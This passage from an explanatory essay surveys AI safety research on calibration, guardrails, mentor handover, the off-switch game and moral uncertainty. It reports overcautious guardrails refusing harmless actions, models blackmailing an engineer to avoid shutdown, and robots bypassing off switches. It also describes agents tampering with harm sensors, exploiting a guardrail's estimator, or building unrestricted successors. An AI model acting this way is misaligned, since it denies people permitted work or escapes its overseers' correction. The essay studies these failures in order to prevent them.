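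The proof depends on misleading data rarely pushing the true theory's probability very low. Let W be 1 divided by that probability. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a price ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1 in k. In the example, W starts at 2, so the chance that it ever reaches 25 is at most 2/25, or 8%. There is therefore at least a 92% chance that the true theory's probability always stays above 4%, which keeps the theory on the list. The highest estimate on the list is then at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

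This result holds even if the world changes or the agent's own actions affect the data. A simpler rule uses only the theory with the largest product of probability and estimated harm. That product is 0.00095 for A and 0.025 for B, so the rule selects B and also gives 50%. But the simpler rule's guarantee requires independent observations from an unchanging process, and it holds only after an unspecified amount of data.

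The stronger guarantee requires more caution when there are many theories. If a system starts with a million equally likely ones, α must be below 1 in 20 million for a 95% guarantee. The guardrail would then have to take into account almost any theory that the data hadn't practically ruled out.

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine that could explode. An agent chose one of ten levers each turn, for up to 25 turns. If a payout was too high, the machine exploded and the game ended. The agent started with 1,024 equally likely theories about the payouts. Before each turn, a guardrail removed any lever whose estimated chance of causing an explosion was above a set limit.

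Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α near 0 blocked almost everything, so the agent seldom died but earned little. With α near 1, it blocked very little and the agent often died. At values in between, the cautious rule sometimes did slightly better than simple averaging and sometimes slightly worse. The mathematical guarantee is meaningful in this game only when α is below 1/1,024, where the guardrail blocks nearly everything.

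The risk limit also mattered. Even with a guardrail that used the true probabilities, the agent often died when the limit was 10% per turn, because taking a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

### What the bound leaves open

The guarantee fails if the true theory isn't among those the system considers. A theory that starts with zero probability stays there whatever the data show. Bengio regards missing theories as the most serious danger in his approach. An extra theory only makes the system more careful than necessary, and further training can correct probabilities that are slightly off. But a network that gives a good theory almost no probability will almost never generate it, so checking the network's own output won't reveal the omission.

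His remedy is to search more widely for theories, including all those in the scientific literature. The system would also initially favor published theories, because it could describe them briefly by citing them. An AI that had absorbed them all would miss only theories that humans had also missed. That would be a great improvement, but it would help least with new technologies, where the right theory may not exist yet.

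The guardrail may also make the opposite mistake and refuse harmless actions. Under one theory, for example, everything goes on as before until a certain new bridge opens, and then disaster follows. No observation made before the opening counts against this theory, and a system that keeps the bridge closed never sees what would happen afterward. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an unsolved problem. Refusing can also do harm, for instance when it blocks the release of a medicine.

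If the 95% and 5% in the example were reliable, averaging would be the better rule. At a 2.6% risk, acting is worthwhile on average unless the harm is more than about 37 times as large as the benefit. A catastrophe would far exceed that ratio, so someone who weighed the average risk against the stakes would also refuse. The cautious rule matters most when the harm is moderate or when the system's probabilities for its theories may be badly wrong. The second case is a good reason to want the rule, because overconfidence is common.

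A capable agent might also look for ways around the guardrail. In practice a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and the agent could learn to propose actions whose danger the network underestimates. The agent could also tamper with the records. As long as the sensors work, "this causes harm" and "this causes the sensors to record harm" fit the data equally well, so the system can't learn which theory is right. With a small enough α, the system would probably keep both. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harm, the guardrail could then block the first attempt to tamper.

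### Golden Handcuffs

An overcautious system could let someone trustworthy try new things first. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, design an agent that does this. It learns from rewards that actually lie between 0 and 1, but its initial beliefs allow for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number the designer chooses. After a long run of good rewards, the agent could gain little by changing its behavior and, as far as it knows, might lose a great deal.

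At each step the agent estimates its *value*, an average of the future rewards it expects, in which earlier ones count for more. If it sees a probability p of getting −L forever, its value can be no higher than:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1) × p

When the value falls to −1 or below, the agent hands control to a mentor for that step. The mentor can be a human operator or an AI that people already trust. Unlike the harm bound, this method averages over theories, but the imagined loss is so large that even a small probability of it is enough to trigger a handover. If L is 999, the 2.6% risk from the earlier example would lower the value to about −25.

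The agent also hands control to mentors at random so that it can learn from what they do. The chance of a random handover is 10% per step at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million, and each one lasts for many steps. The mentors' share of the time eventually shrinks toward zero, but this can take very long. If the agent weights a reward 100 steps away a little over a third as much as an immediate one, mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time around step one million and about a quarter of the time around step one billion.

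Ebtekar and Cohen prove two theorems. The first is that, over time, the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, on nearly all steps. For this to hold, the agent's initial beliefs must give the true environment some probability, actual rewards must never be negative, and the agent must pick that mentor often enough.

The second theorem concerns safety. If L is large enough, the agent never causes an event that a short computer program can recognize unless a mentor has caused it first. Nobody has to tell the agent which events are bad, and a mentor only has to know some safe action, not every dangerous one. But the mentors must be safe themselves, because the agent may cause an event after they have caused it often enough.

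The safety proof relies on the agent's initial beliefs covering every environment that a computer program could simulate, including strange ones. For any simple event that has never happened, such as the opening of a particular valve, these beliefs include a world that matches everything so far but gives a reward of −L forever once the valve opens. The shorter the description of the event, the more probable the agent considers that world. Theories like the one about the bridge, which was a problem for the harm bound, keep this agent safe.

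The drawback is that each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the L required. A description of 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, would require an L of at least 10³⁰, and few catastrophes have descriptions that short.

A large L also weakens the performance theorem, which limits the agent's total squared shortfall against the best mentor over the first T steps. One term of that limit is 6 × (L + 1)² × T^(2/3). Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total can never exceed T anyway, so the theorem is uninformative until T is larger than this term:

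| L | Risk of permanent loss that forces a handover | Steps before the performance theorem can be informative |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20% | Over 200 million |
| 99 | 2% | Over 200 trillion |
| 999 | 0.2% | Over 200 quintillion |

These are worst-case limits, and a practical version might learn much faster. But no one can build the agent exactly as described, because no computer can carry out its calculations. Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments with an approximation, and they say experiments are needed to find out whether designers can find a useful balance between performance and safety.

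They also point out that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad. If a simple description fits a result that only a superhuman agent could achieve, such as a cure that no mentor could find, the agent's restrictions would prevent it too. Another weakness is that the agent might build a successor without these restrictions. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

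### Whether a truly intelligent system would doubt itself

All this machinery would be unnecessary if intelligence brought caution with it. Richard Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, argues that it would. His targets are stories in which an AI follows its instructions to a disastrous conclusion. In one of them, an AI with orders to maximize human happiness forces everyone onto a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. His argument has four steps:

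1. A superintelligent AI would know that its reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts are vague, its probabilities may contain errors, and it often has to stop searching before it has considered everything.
2. In the stories, the AI carries out its plan even when its programmers tell it that the plan comes from a design error. It must therefore treat its own conclusions as beyond question.
3. An AI that knew it was fallible and acted as if it were infallible would be deeply inconsistent. It would presumably have ignored other evidence in the same way, and so would never have become superintelligent.
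4. The disasters are therefore extremely implausible. If anyone did build such an AI, it would probably notice the contradiction and recommend a better design.

The first step is hard to dispute. A commenter on Loosemore's essay attacked the second. Suppose programmers want benevolence but write code that rewards something slightly different. The AI could understand perfectly well what they meant and still pursue what the code rewards. It would not be treating its reasoning as infallible, because its prediction that the drip maximizes its goal would be correct. Loosemore replied that this repeats the view he was criticizing. But the reply doesn't remove the difficulty, since an AI can be right about every fact and still have the wrong goal. (An AI that was unsure what people wanted would have a reason to listen to them.)

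The third step assumes that knowing one is fallible in general is enough to prevent particular mistakes. People know they make mistakes but still give ranges that are too narrow. Highly capable systems can also be unreliable at judging their own work, as the coding agents were when they overrated their patches. Loosemore expected rigid, logic-based AI to fail and preferred designs closer to neural networks, which he thought would be stable. Today's leading models are neural networks, and many are overconfident.

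A weaker version of the third step is more convincing. An AI that could run a large organization or design its own successor would have had to learn from many failures. If it were too sure of everything, it would keep wasting effort on plans that didn't work, and it could fix much of the problem by lowering all its confidence estimates. This is a good reason to expect very capable systems to be less overconfident in general, but a weaker reason to expect the same in rare or new situations, where they have few results to learn from. An AI could also do great damage before it had corrected all its errors.

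The fourth step raises the question of what the AI would do about its doubts. Loosemore proposes "checking code" that makes the AI ask its programmers before acting. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who liked the idea but worried that an AI designed to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore asks why the AI would do that without first asking the programmers whether they minded.

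Whether an AI would rewire its programmers to gain their approval depends on its design. If it is built to maximize approval, rewiring them is an effective way to get more of it. If it must have permission before it takes any major step, rewiring them without asking breaks the rule. Loosemore is right that designers could choose to require permission. But the safety would then come from the designers' choice, so this part of his case doesn't show that intelligence alone would make an AI cautious.

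### Humble, cautious and multilateral

In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel accepts that superintelligent AI might well cause human extinction, but thinks people could reduce the risk by designing it to be humble, cautious and multilateral.

A humble AI would recognize a significant chance that those who disagree with it are right, even if they know much less. Schwitzgebel compares such an AI to a professor who could out-argue any student about Kant but still allows that a student's reading might be correct. To stay humble, the professor can imagine an equally expert philosopher who disagrees, and an AI could imagine another superintelligence that disagrees with it.

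A cautious AI would often refrain from doing what it thought best if that would be disruptive. It would try a small version first, then wait to see how people reacted. A multilateral AI would seek the approval of people, and of AI systems with different designs and goals, before it acted. It would have to win that approval honestly, presenting both sides of an argument and manipulating no one.

Schwitzgebel gives another reason for going slowly that applies even to an excellent forecaster. If there are several superintelligent systems, each will react to what the others do. To predict another system's reaction, an AI might have to reproduce all of that system's reasoning, and it can't do that if both are already working at full capacity. None of them could then predict the consequences of a major action.

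Schwitzgebel finds precedents in Edmund Burke's preference for gradual reform and in Daoism, an ancient Chinese philosophy. A Daoist superintelligence might value human life as a nature lover values wild animals, and leave it alone. Commenters on the post found this less reassuring, because people who love nature also manage it, and an AI that saw humans as wildlife might manage them without asking. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree with an early comment that the Daoist attitude could be unstable. His proposal protects people more by requiring the AI to seek their approval than by relying on its appreciation of them.

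### Mistakes at the edge of ability

*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a January 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that calibration is hardest at the edge of a system's ability, where even its concepts may be wrong. An AI can learn how far to trust itself on familiar problems by comparing its answers with the results, but it has no results to compare with on a problem that nobody has solved.

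Having the wrong concepts is worse than having the wrong probabilities. The rain forecaster who ignored runs of wet days couldn't have found her mistake by lowering her confidence a little, because her model couldn't represent runs. An AI with a similar gap would not have the true theory among the theories it considers, so the harm bound wouldn't protect anyone.

A more capable AI system still has limits. It makes fewer mistakes on any given task, but people will also give it harder tasks. If it goes from bookkeeping to redesigning a power grid, its mistakes may become rarer but do more damage in total.

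Small, reversible steps are useful because they don't depend on the AI's confidence being accurate. If engineers test a new control system on one town's grid, they can discover a problem that neither they nor the AI had a concept of. Such a test works only if the small version resembles the large one and the harm shows up in time. A grid might run well in one town and fail when a thousand towns are connected.

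### The unilateralist's curse

Even if each AI is quite reliable, a group of them may not be. Suppose that ten agents can each carry out a certain harmful action, and that each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is a good idea. The chance that at least one of them acts is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

If an action takes only one person, a single dissenter can carry it out even when 99% of people think it is a mistake. Philosophers call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*, and Schwitzgebel describes it without using the name. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, since the agent who most overestimates a plan is the most likely to go ahead.

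To bring the group's risk down to 5%, each agent would have to reduce its own chance of error from 5% to about 0.5%. Requiring agreement is much easier. The table also shows what happens to good actions, if each agent has an independent 60% chance of recognizing one:

| Agents who must agree | Chance that the harmful action goes ahead | Chance that a good action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Over 99.9% |
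| 2 | 8.6% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| All 10 | Almost 0 | 0.6% |

Requiring two or three agents to agree prevents most of the harm with few downsides, but giving every agent a veto blocks nearly every action, including good ones.

These figures assume that the agents make their mistakes independently. If ten copies of one model shared the same error, they would all act or all refrain, so the chance of harm would be 5% however many had to agree. This supports Schwitzgebel's suggestion that an AI should consult both people and systems designed differently from itself.

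A single agent that gets ten separate opportunities to make the mistake has the same 40% chance of making it at least once. An AI that considers thousands of risky actions therefore needs a much lower error rate than one that considers a few.

### Whether trained humility would last

Schwitzgebel says that developers could probably design a superintelligent AI to be humble. With current methods, they would have to train a neural network to behave humbly, and that behavior might not carry over to new situations. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". At Anthropic, the AI company where Lindsey works, efforts to shape the character of its model Claude have often changed Claude's behavior only in narrow contexts.

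An earlier study at Anthropic shows both the problem and a partial remedy. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut the model down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included thoughtful reasoning about ethics, misbehavior fell to about 3%.

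A set of quite different conversations, where a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice, worked as well as the best of these with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on them also did better on a broader set of tests. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

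Kutasov and colleagues measured misbehavior, so their results apply only indirectly to humility. A model that has seen many examples of an AI asking permission may learn to ask only in similar situations. Teaching it why and when its judgment might fail seems more promising. Even then, developers can't test a model on the decisions that matter most, because they can't give it a real chance to cause a catastrophe. Models trained to report their confidence already do so less accurately on unfamiliar questions, so there is little reason to assume that humility would transfer to those decisions by itself.

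It may also become harder to check whether the doubt a model expresses in its answer affects its decision. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Someone reading a model's written reasoning might therefore not notice if its expressed doubt had no effect. Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activations directly.

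A separate guardrail or an automatic handover to a mentor could be a backup, because neither depends on the agent's character. But practical versions would probably use neural networks to estimate which theories are plausible and how much harm those theories predict. Those networks would need training too, and their estimates could also be wrong in situations unlike those in their training data.

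## Wrong predictions and wrong values

An agent can predict exactly what its action will do and still do something terrible, because it wants the wrong result. A *factual mistake* is a bad choice caused by a belief about the world that is false or held with the wrong confidence, while a *moral mistake* is one caused by wrong aims or by giving outcomes the wrong weights. Better calibration directly reduces only factual mistakes.

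Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, describes a woman called Anne who spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee because she thinks it is sugar. Changing what Anne wants and what she knows gives four cases:

| | Anne wants to sweeten the coffee | Anne wants to kill Bill |
|---|---|---|
| She knows which jar is which | Bill gets sweet coffee | Bill dies |
| She has the jars mixed up | Bill dies | Bill gets sweet coffee |

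In Harman's story, Anne means well but has the jars mixed up, so labels would save Bill's life. If Anne wanted to kill him, the same labels would lead to his death, because only her mistake was keeping him alive.

Calibration can help a wrongdoer in the same way. Suppose a swindler gains 1 point for each person who falls for his trick and loses 3 points for each person who reports him instead. He gains on average only if people are more than 75% likely to fall for it. If the true chance is 80% but he estimates it at 60%, he won't try the trick, whereas accurate calibration would lead him to go ahead and cheat people.

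Ben, the imaginary forecaster who could tell likely claims from unlikely ones, would make an even better swindler, because he could pick out the people most likely to fall for the trick. Carol, who gives everyone a 90% chance of falling for it, would lose more than she gained and probably soon go out of business. But calibration can also protect people, since a swindler who learns he is likely to be caught may give up.

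### How sure is sure enough

Facts and values are harder to separate when someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to act on. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that scientists make this kind of decision whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so they must judge whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

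Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He also wondered whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

Suppose two regulators agree that a food additive is safe with probability 0.97. One thinks that approving an unsafe additive would do 10 times as much harm as approving a safe one would do good. The other thinks it would do 100 times as much. By the threshold formula, L / (G + L), they need different levels of confidence:

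| | Harm is 10 times the benefit | Harm is 100 times the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 10/11 = 0.91 | 100/101 = 0.99 |
| Average value of approving | 0.97 − 0.03 × 10 = 0.67 | 0.97 − 0.03 × 100 = −2.03 |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse |

Neither regulator has made a wrong prediction. They disagree entirely about how much the harm matters, though someone who saw only the decisions might call the first regulator overconfident. More evidence could still settle the case in practice. If further tests raised the probability to 0.995, both would approve, although their values would differ as much as before.

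One objection is that scientists can report the 0.97 and leave the decision to others. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports 0.97 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.97, and so has again judged the evidence strong enough. This reply is weak because a forecaster can state her credence without treating it as settled. Under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, she also gets her best expected score by stating what she believes, whatever the stakes. But she still has to decide when to stop testing and which harms to test for, and those decisions depend on values.

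Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Part of her case concerns the form in which advisers have to report results. If a minister wants to hear "safe" or "unsafe", the adviser has to apply some threshold. A chatbot that answers "Yes, it's safe" has also applied a threshold, and the user may not share the values behind it.

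### Whether ignorance excuses a wrong

People often forgive someone who didn't know the facts. Philosophers disagree about whether they should also forgive someone who didn't know right from wrong.

*Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen, 1999) starts with a walker who trespasses without realizing it. He isn't to blame if he watched for signs and still missed them, but he is if he was careless. So whether he is to blame for trespassing depends on whether he is to blame for his ignorance.

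In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), Rosen defends the same test for moral ignorance as for factual ignorance. He imagines an ancient Sumerian lord who buys and sells captives. Everyone there agreed that it was bad to be a slave, but nobody had ever argued that it was wrong to own one, and Rosen thinks only a "moral genius" would have seen that it was wrong. He concludes that the lord acts wrongly but isn't to blame. He reaches the same verdict on an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons' education but not his daughters', because everyone he takes seriously thinks this is normal.

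Harman agrees that Anne may be blameless for poisoning Bill but thinks the slaveholder is to blame. In her view, people have a moral duty to believe the moral truths that bear on what they do. Someone can fail in this duty even after careful thought, because he cares too little about what matters, such as other people's suffering. She accepts that this makes blame partly a matter of luck, since some people grow up in circumstances that make them morally worse.

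The disagreement is partly about what a person must be aware of to be blamed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* distinguishes awareness that an act is wrong from awareness of the features that make it wrong, such as that it will harm someone. The slaveholder knew that he was making people suffer but not that this made his conduct wrong.

Being unsure is a weaker excuse than having a false belief. In another of Harman's examples, Alice thinks a white powder is equally likely to be cyanide or sugar, and she puts it in Bob's coffee anyway. She doesn't know that she is poisoning him, but she is plainly to blame. Harman, who credits the point to the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, thinks the same can be true of someone who does something without being sure whether it is wrong. Better calibration can therefore remove an excuse. If Alice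 had been innocently certain that the powder was sugar, she would have had the same excuse as Anne.

Overconfidence can itself be a moral failing. The philosopher William FitzPatrick discusses a businessman who closes a firm, wrongly thinking this is acceptable. FitzPatrick argues the businessman may be to blame if he was too confident or dismissive to consider other views properly. Harman finds this persuasive but thinks it covers too few cases, because many people hear the opposing arguments, think hard and still reach the wrong conclusion.

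Weatherson (2019), in *Normative Externalism*, holds that what matters is whether people live up to the correct principles, not whether they live up to their own. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he considers the best argument against this position to be that uncertainty about the right principles should be treated the same way as uncertainty about the facts. Weatherson grants that he treats them differently but denies that this is a problem.

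Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, explains the difference by saying that some facts about the world are beyond anyone's reach, but moral truths are accessible in principle. This doesn't help much with the Sumerian lord, because he may have been able to reach a conclusion in principle even if nobody could reasonably have expected him to.

The dispute is about blame, but the lord's slaves suffered the same harm whether or not he was to blame. A designer who wants to prevent harm therefore has to worry about innocent moral mistakes as much as culpable ones.

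### Calibration when nothing settles the question

A weather forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, but no later event shows whether someone who is 80% sure that eating meat is wrong was right. Nobody can count how many of that person's 80% moral claims turned out true, so her reliability diagram can't be drawn and her Brier score can't be calculated.

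She can check some things. Her credences should at least be consistent, so she shouldn't give 70% to a moral claim and 50% to its denial. She can also predict something that will be settled, such as whether she will still hold the view in ten years or what most philosophers will say in a survey. But this tests how well she predicts opinions. A Sumerian who forecast that each person he asked would approve of slavery could have had a perfect record and still been wrong about slavery. (On some philosophical views, a moral claim is true for a person if she would accept it after ideal reflection. That would give moral claims an outcome of a sort, but nobody can carry out the ideal reflection to see what it is.)

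Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from a research organization that studies the long-term effects of AI, observes that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with practices such as slavery, brutal punishment or the subjugation of women. Often these practices were not obviously wrong even to their victims. This history gives a rough base rate for moral error, which is a good reason to be less sure of today's moral opinions. But it leaves people in the position of Ann, the forecaster who gave every claim the same probability, because they can't use it to identify which of their opinions are false.

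*Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book by the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, offers a method for making decisions without first settling such questions. A person gives each moral theory a credence, rates how good or bad each option is under each theory, and picks the option with the best average rating, weighted by credence. This is the usual expected value calculation, with moral theories in place of possible facts.

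Suppose someone is 90% sure that she ought to keep a certain promise and that breaking it would be a minor wrong, worth −1. She also thinks there is a 10% chance that keeping it would be a serious wrong, worth −20. The averages are:

- keeping the promise: 0.1 × (−20) = −2
- breaking the promise: 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9

She should therefore break the promise, even though she is 90% sure that she ought to keep it. The answer depends heavily on the numbers. If the serious wrong were worth −5 instead of −20, keeping the promise would average −0.5 and be the better choice. The −1 and the −20 may come from quite different moral theories, and it is often unclear how to put them on one scale. For theories that can't be compared, the book proposes methods that resemble voting.

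Some philosophers reject the whole approach. Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, discusses a case with the same structure as the promise and argues that if the act is in fact required, the person should do it despite any doubts. Otherwise, Harman argues, holding a false moral view would be an excuse. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, denies that moral recklessness is a wrong. He thinks that people who tried to avoid it would have an unattractive motive that philosophers call "moral fetishism", which is roughly caring about not doing wrong instead of caring about the people their actions affect. Hedden considers the search for a theory of choice under moral uncertainty "doomed to failure".

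These objections may be correct about what makes an act right or wrong, but they are little help to someone who doesn't know which moral theory is true. That person can use the averaging method, but its results are only as good as the credences used, and no track record can show whether those are any good.

### What moral mistakes could cost

Forethought argues that humanity could lose most of the future's value through moral mistakes alone, even if it survives, becomes very rich and gives people most of what they want. This could happen without any wrong predictions, and the people living in that future might be entirely content with it.

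One of its examples is a future full of "happiness machines", blissful beings who have no real autonomy and never grow or change. If conscious experience is all that matters, this might be close to the best possible future, and a world of friendship, art and striving would waste resources that could have supported more bliss. If friendship and knowledge matter in themselves, the happiness machines might be worth almost nothing.

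The treatment of digital minds raises a similar problem. People might own such minds and use them as they liked, which could be a great wrong. But if digital minds had full voting rights and multiplied faster than people, they would soon control society, and under some moral views that would mean losing nearly everything worthwhile. Forethought argues that there is often no safe option that is acceptable under most reasonable moral views.

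A simple model in the essay illustrates how one mistake could do so much damage. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The factors average 0.5, but the product averages only 1/2⁵, or about 3%. Suppose one future scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth, and another scores 0.74 on all five. Their average scores are the same, but their values are not:

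- one bad factor: 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.07
- five fairly good factors: 0.74⁵ = 0.22

This result depends on multiplying the five factors. If the value of the future were their average, both futures would be worth 0.74, and no single mistake could remove more than a fifth of the total. The factors also probably aren't independent, since a society that thinks carefully about one moral question is likely to think carefully about others. Forethought gives separate arguments that most plausible moral views set a narrow target, but warns that judgments about such distant futures are especially open to bias because experience constrains them so little.

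"Most of the value" means most of the value of the best achievable future. A future could have less than half that value and still be wonderful by today's standards.

Better knowledge could prevent some of these losses. Forethought notes that people might mistreat digital minds because they falsely believe these minds are mere tools. If the error is about whether such minds can suffer, it may be factual, and evidence about how they work could help correct it.

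### The off-switch game

If people can't be sure that they have given a machine the right values, they can try to build one that is also unsure whether its values are right. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is designed to do what is best for a human but is uncertain exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off.

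Suppose the robot believes that an act has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows which case is the real one, the other two options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- waiting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot does better by waiting, because the human will veto the act only if it is bad. So the robot has no reason to disable its off switch, even without being told to leave it alone.

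The incentive to wait comes from the information in the human's choice. If a random power cut, rather than the human, could stop the robot, waiting would be worth between 0 and 4, so acting at once would be at least as good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly rational human, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is the smaller of the expected gain from the good case (here 8) and the expected loss from the bad case (here 4). The advantage is therefore positive whenever the robot thinks both cases are possible.

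The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes surer. It also shrinks if the human sometimes makes the wrong choice. If she does so with probability e, whether the act is good or bad, waiting is worth 8 × (1 − e) − 4 × e = 8 − 12e. That is better than acting at once only if e is below one third. The same calculation for more confident robots gives much stricter limits:

| Robot's confidence that the act is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate at which waiting stops being better |
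|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.70 | 9.90 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is completely sure gains nothing by waiting for the human's decision, and if it thinks she could make any mistake, it will prefer to bypass her. That can be the right policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

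A robot that is overconfident about what people want will act without giving them the chance to switch it off, even when it needs their judgment. Suppose the true chance that the act is good is 80%, but the robot believes it is 99% and knows that the human chooses wrongly 5% of the time. The robot will act at once and get an average payoff of 4, although waiting for the human to decide would have brought 7.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident about the value of its actions, and ineffective if it is underconfident. In their model, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted.

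Their model of human error assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this assumption, and another about the robot's beliefs, unrealistic in most cases. It works out what the robot would do for any pattern of beliefs and human errors.

A more basic objection is that the robot may stop deferring to the human once it has learned enough about what she wants. Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. In the game, the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, use those sources to learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

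This would do no harm if the robot always learned the right values. But suppose its initial beliefs allow the act to be worth only +5 or +10, when it is really worth −20. The robot will see no point in waiting, and if the human reaches for the switch, it will have to conclude that she is making a mistake. The harm bounds in the previous section also fail when the true theory isn't on the list.

The game also replaces the moral question of what is right with the factual question of what the human wants. The robot could become very good at predicting that. If the human were a Sumerian lord, a perfectly calibrated robot would help him manage his slaves and wait for his permission before freeing any of them.

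### Rules that override one's own reasoning

Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a safeguard called an *ethical injunction*, a rule that an agent keeps even when it concludes that breaking it would be right. The safeguard doesn't depend on the agent being uncertain. For an AI still in development, he suggests a rule that it should shut itself down if it ever decides that deceiving its programmers is right.

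When an AI concludes that it should deceive its programmers, the argument goes, that conclusion is more likely to come from a fault than from a real exception. Suppose that deceiving them would be right in 1 situation out of 10,000, and that the AI's reasoning wrongly recommends it in 1% of the others. Over 10,000 situations, the AI would decide to deceive them wrongly about 100 times and rightly at most once, so any such decision would almost certainly be a mistake. A rule against deceiving them works whether the fault lies in the AI's predictions or in its values, because it applies whatever the AI's reasons are.

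Yudkowsky gives two reasons for people to have such rules too. The first is that people are prone to corruption, so someone who concludes that he should rob banks for the greater good has probably been misled by his own interests. The second is that some actions, such as deceiving oneself, seem to work for a long time and then fail disastrously for reasons the person never considered.

A well-calibrated agent would seem to need no fixed rule, because it could allow for all this in its calculations. Yudkowsky answers that it would do the new calculation with the same faulty reasoning. If an AI had decided to turn the Earth into paperclips, he would want it to shut down automatically rather than consider whether the warnings against this applied to its case.

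The drawback is that the rule also applies in the rare cases where breaking it would be right. During the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs boarded a ferry to sink a cargo of heavy water bound for Germany's nuclear program. A watchman discovered them but let them stay after they told him they were hiding from the Gestapo. One of them considered warning him but decided that it might endanger the mission. The ferry sank and 18 people died. A rule against ever killing an innocent person who has helped you would have forbidden the sabotage. Yudkowsky could not bring himself to condemn the saboteurs, although he thought Germany probably wouldn't have built a bomb anyway.

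Someone also has to choose the rules, and that choice can itself be a moral mistake. A commenter pointed out that people's upbringing might lead them to include "never question our noble leader". It is also hard to make an AI keep the rules if it can rewrite its own code. Yudkowsky thought this was possible in principle but admitted he hadn't worked out the mathematics.

### Inconsistent failures and systematic ones

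*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides AI failures by whether a model goes wrong in the same way each time or in different ways. This division is easy to confuse with the one between factual and moral mistakes.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. One model always answers 120, and another answers 80 half the time and 120 the other half. The average squared error is 400 for both. For the first model, all of it is *bias*, a consistent deviation from the right answer. For the second, all of it is *variance*, because its answers average exactly 100 but scatter around it. In general:

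error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues use the term *error-incoherence* for the share of the error that comes from variance. This share is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family answer most questions at least 30 times. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. The tasks included science questions, coding problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Hard questions take longer, which might explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but a considerably larger share of their error came from variance.

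Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, the total error drops from 10 to 3, but incoherence rises from 40% to 67%.

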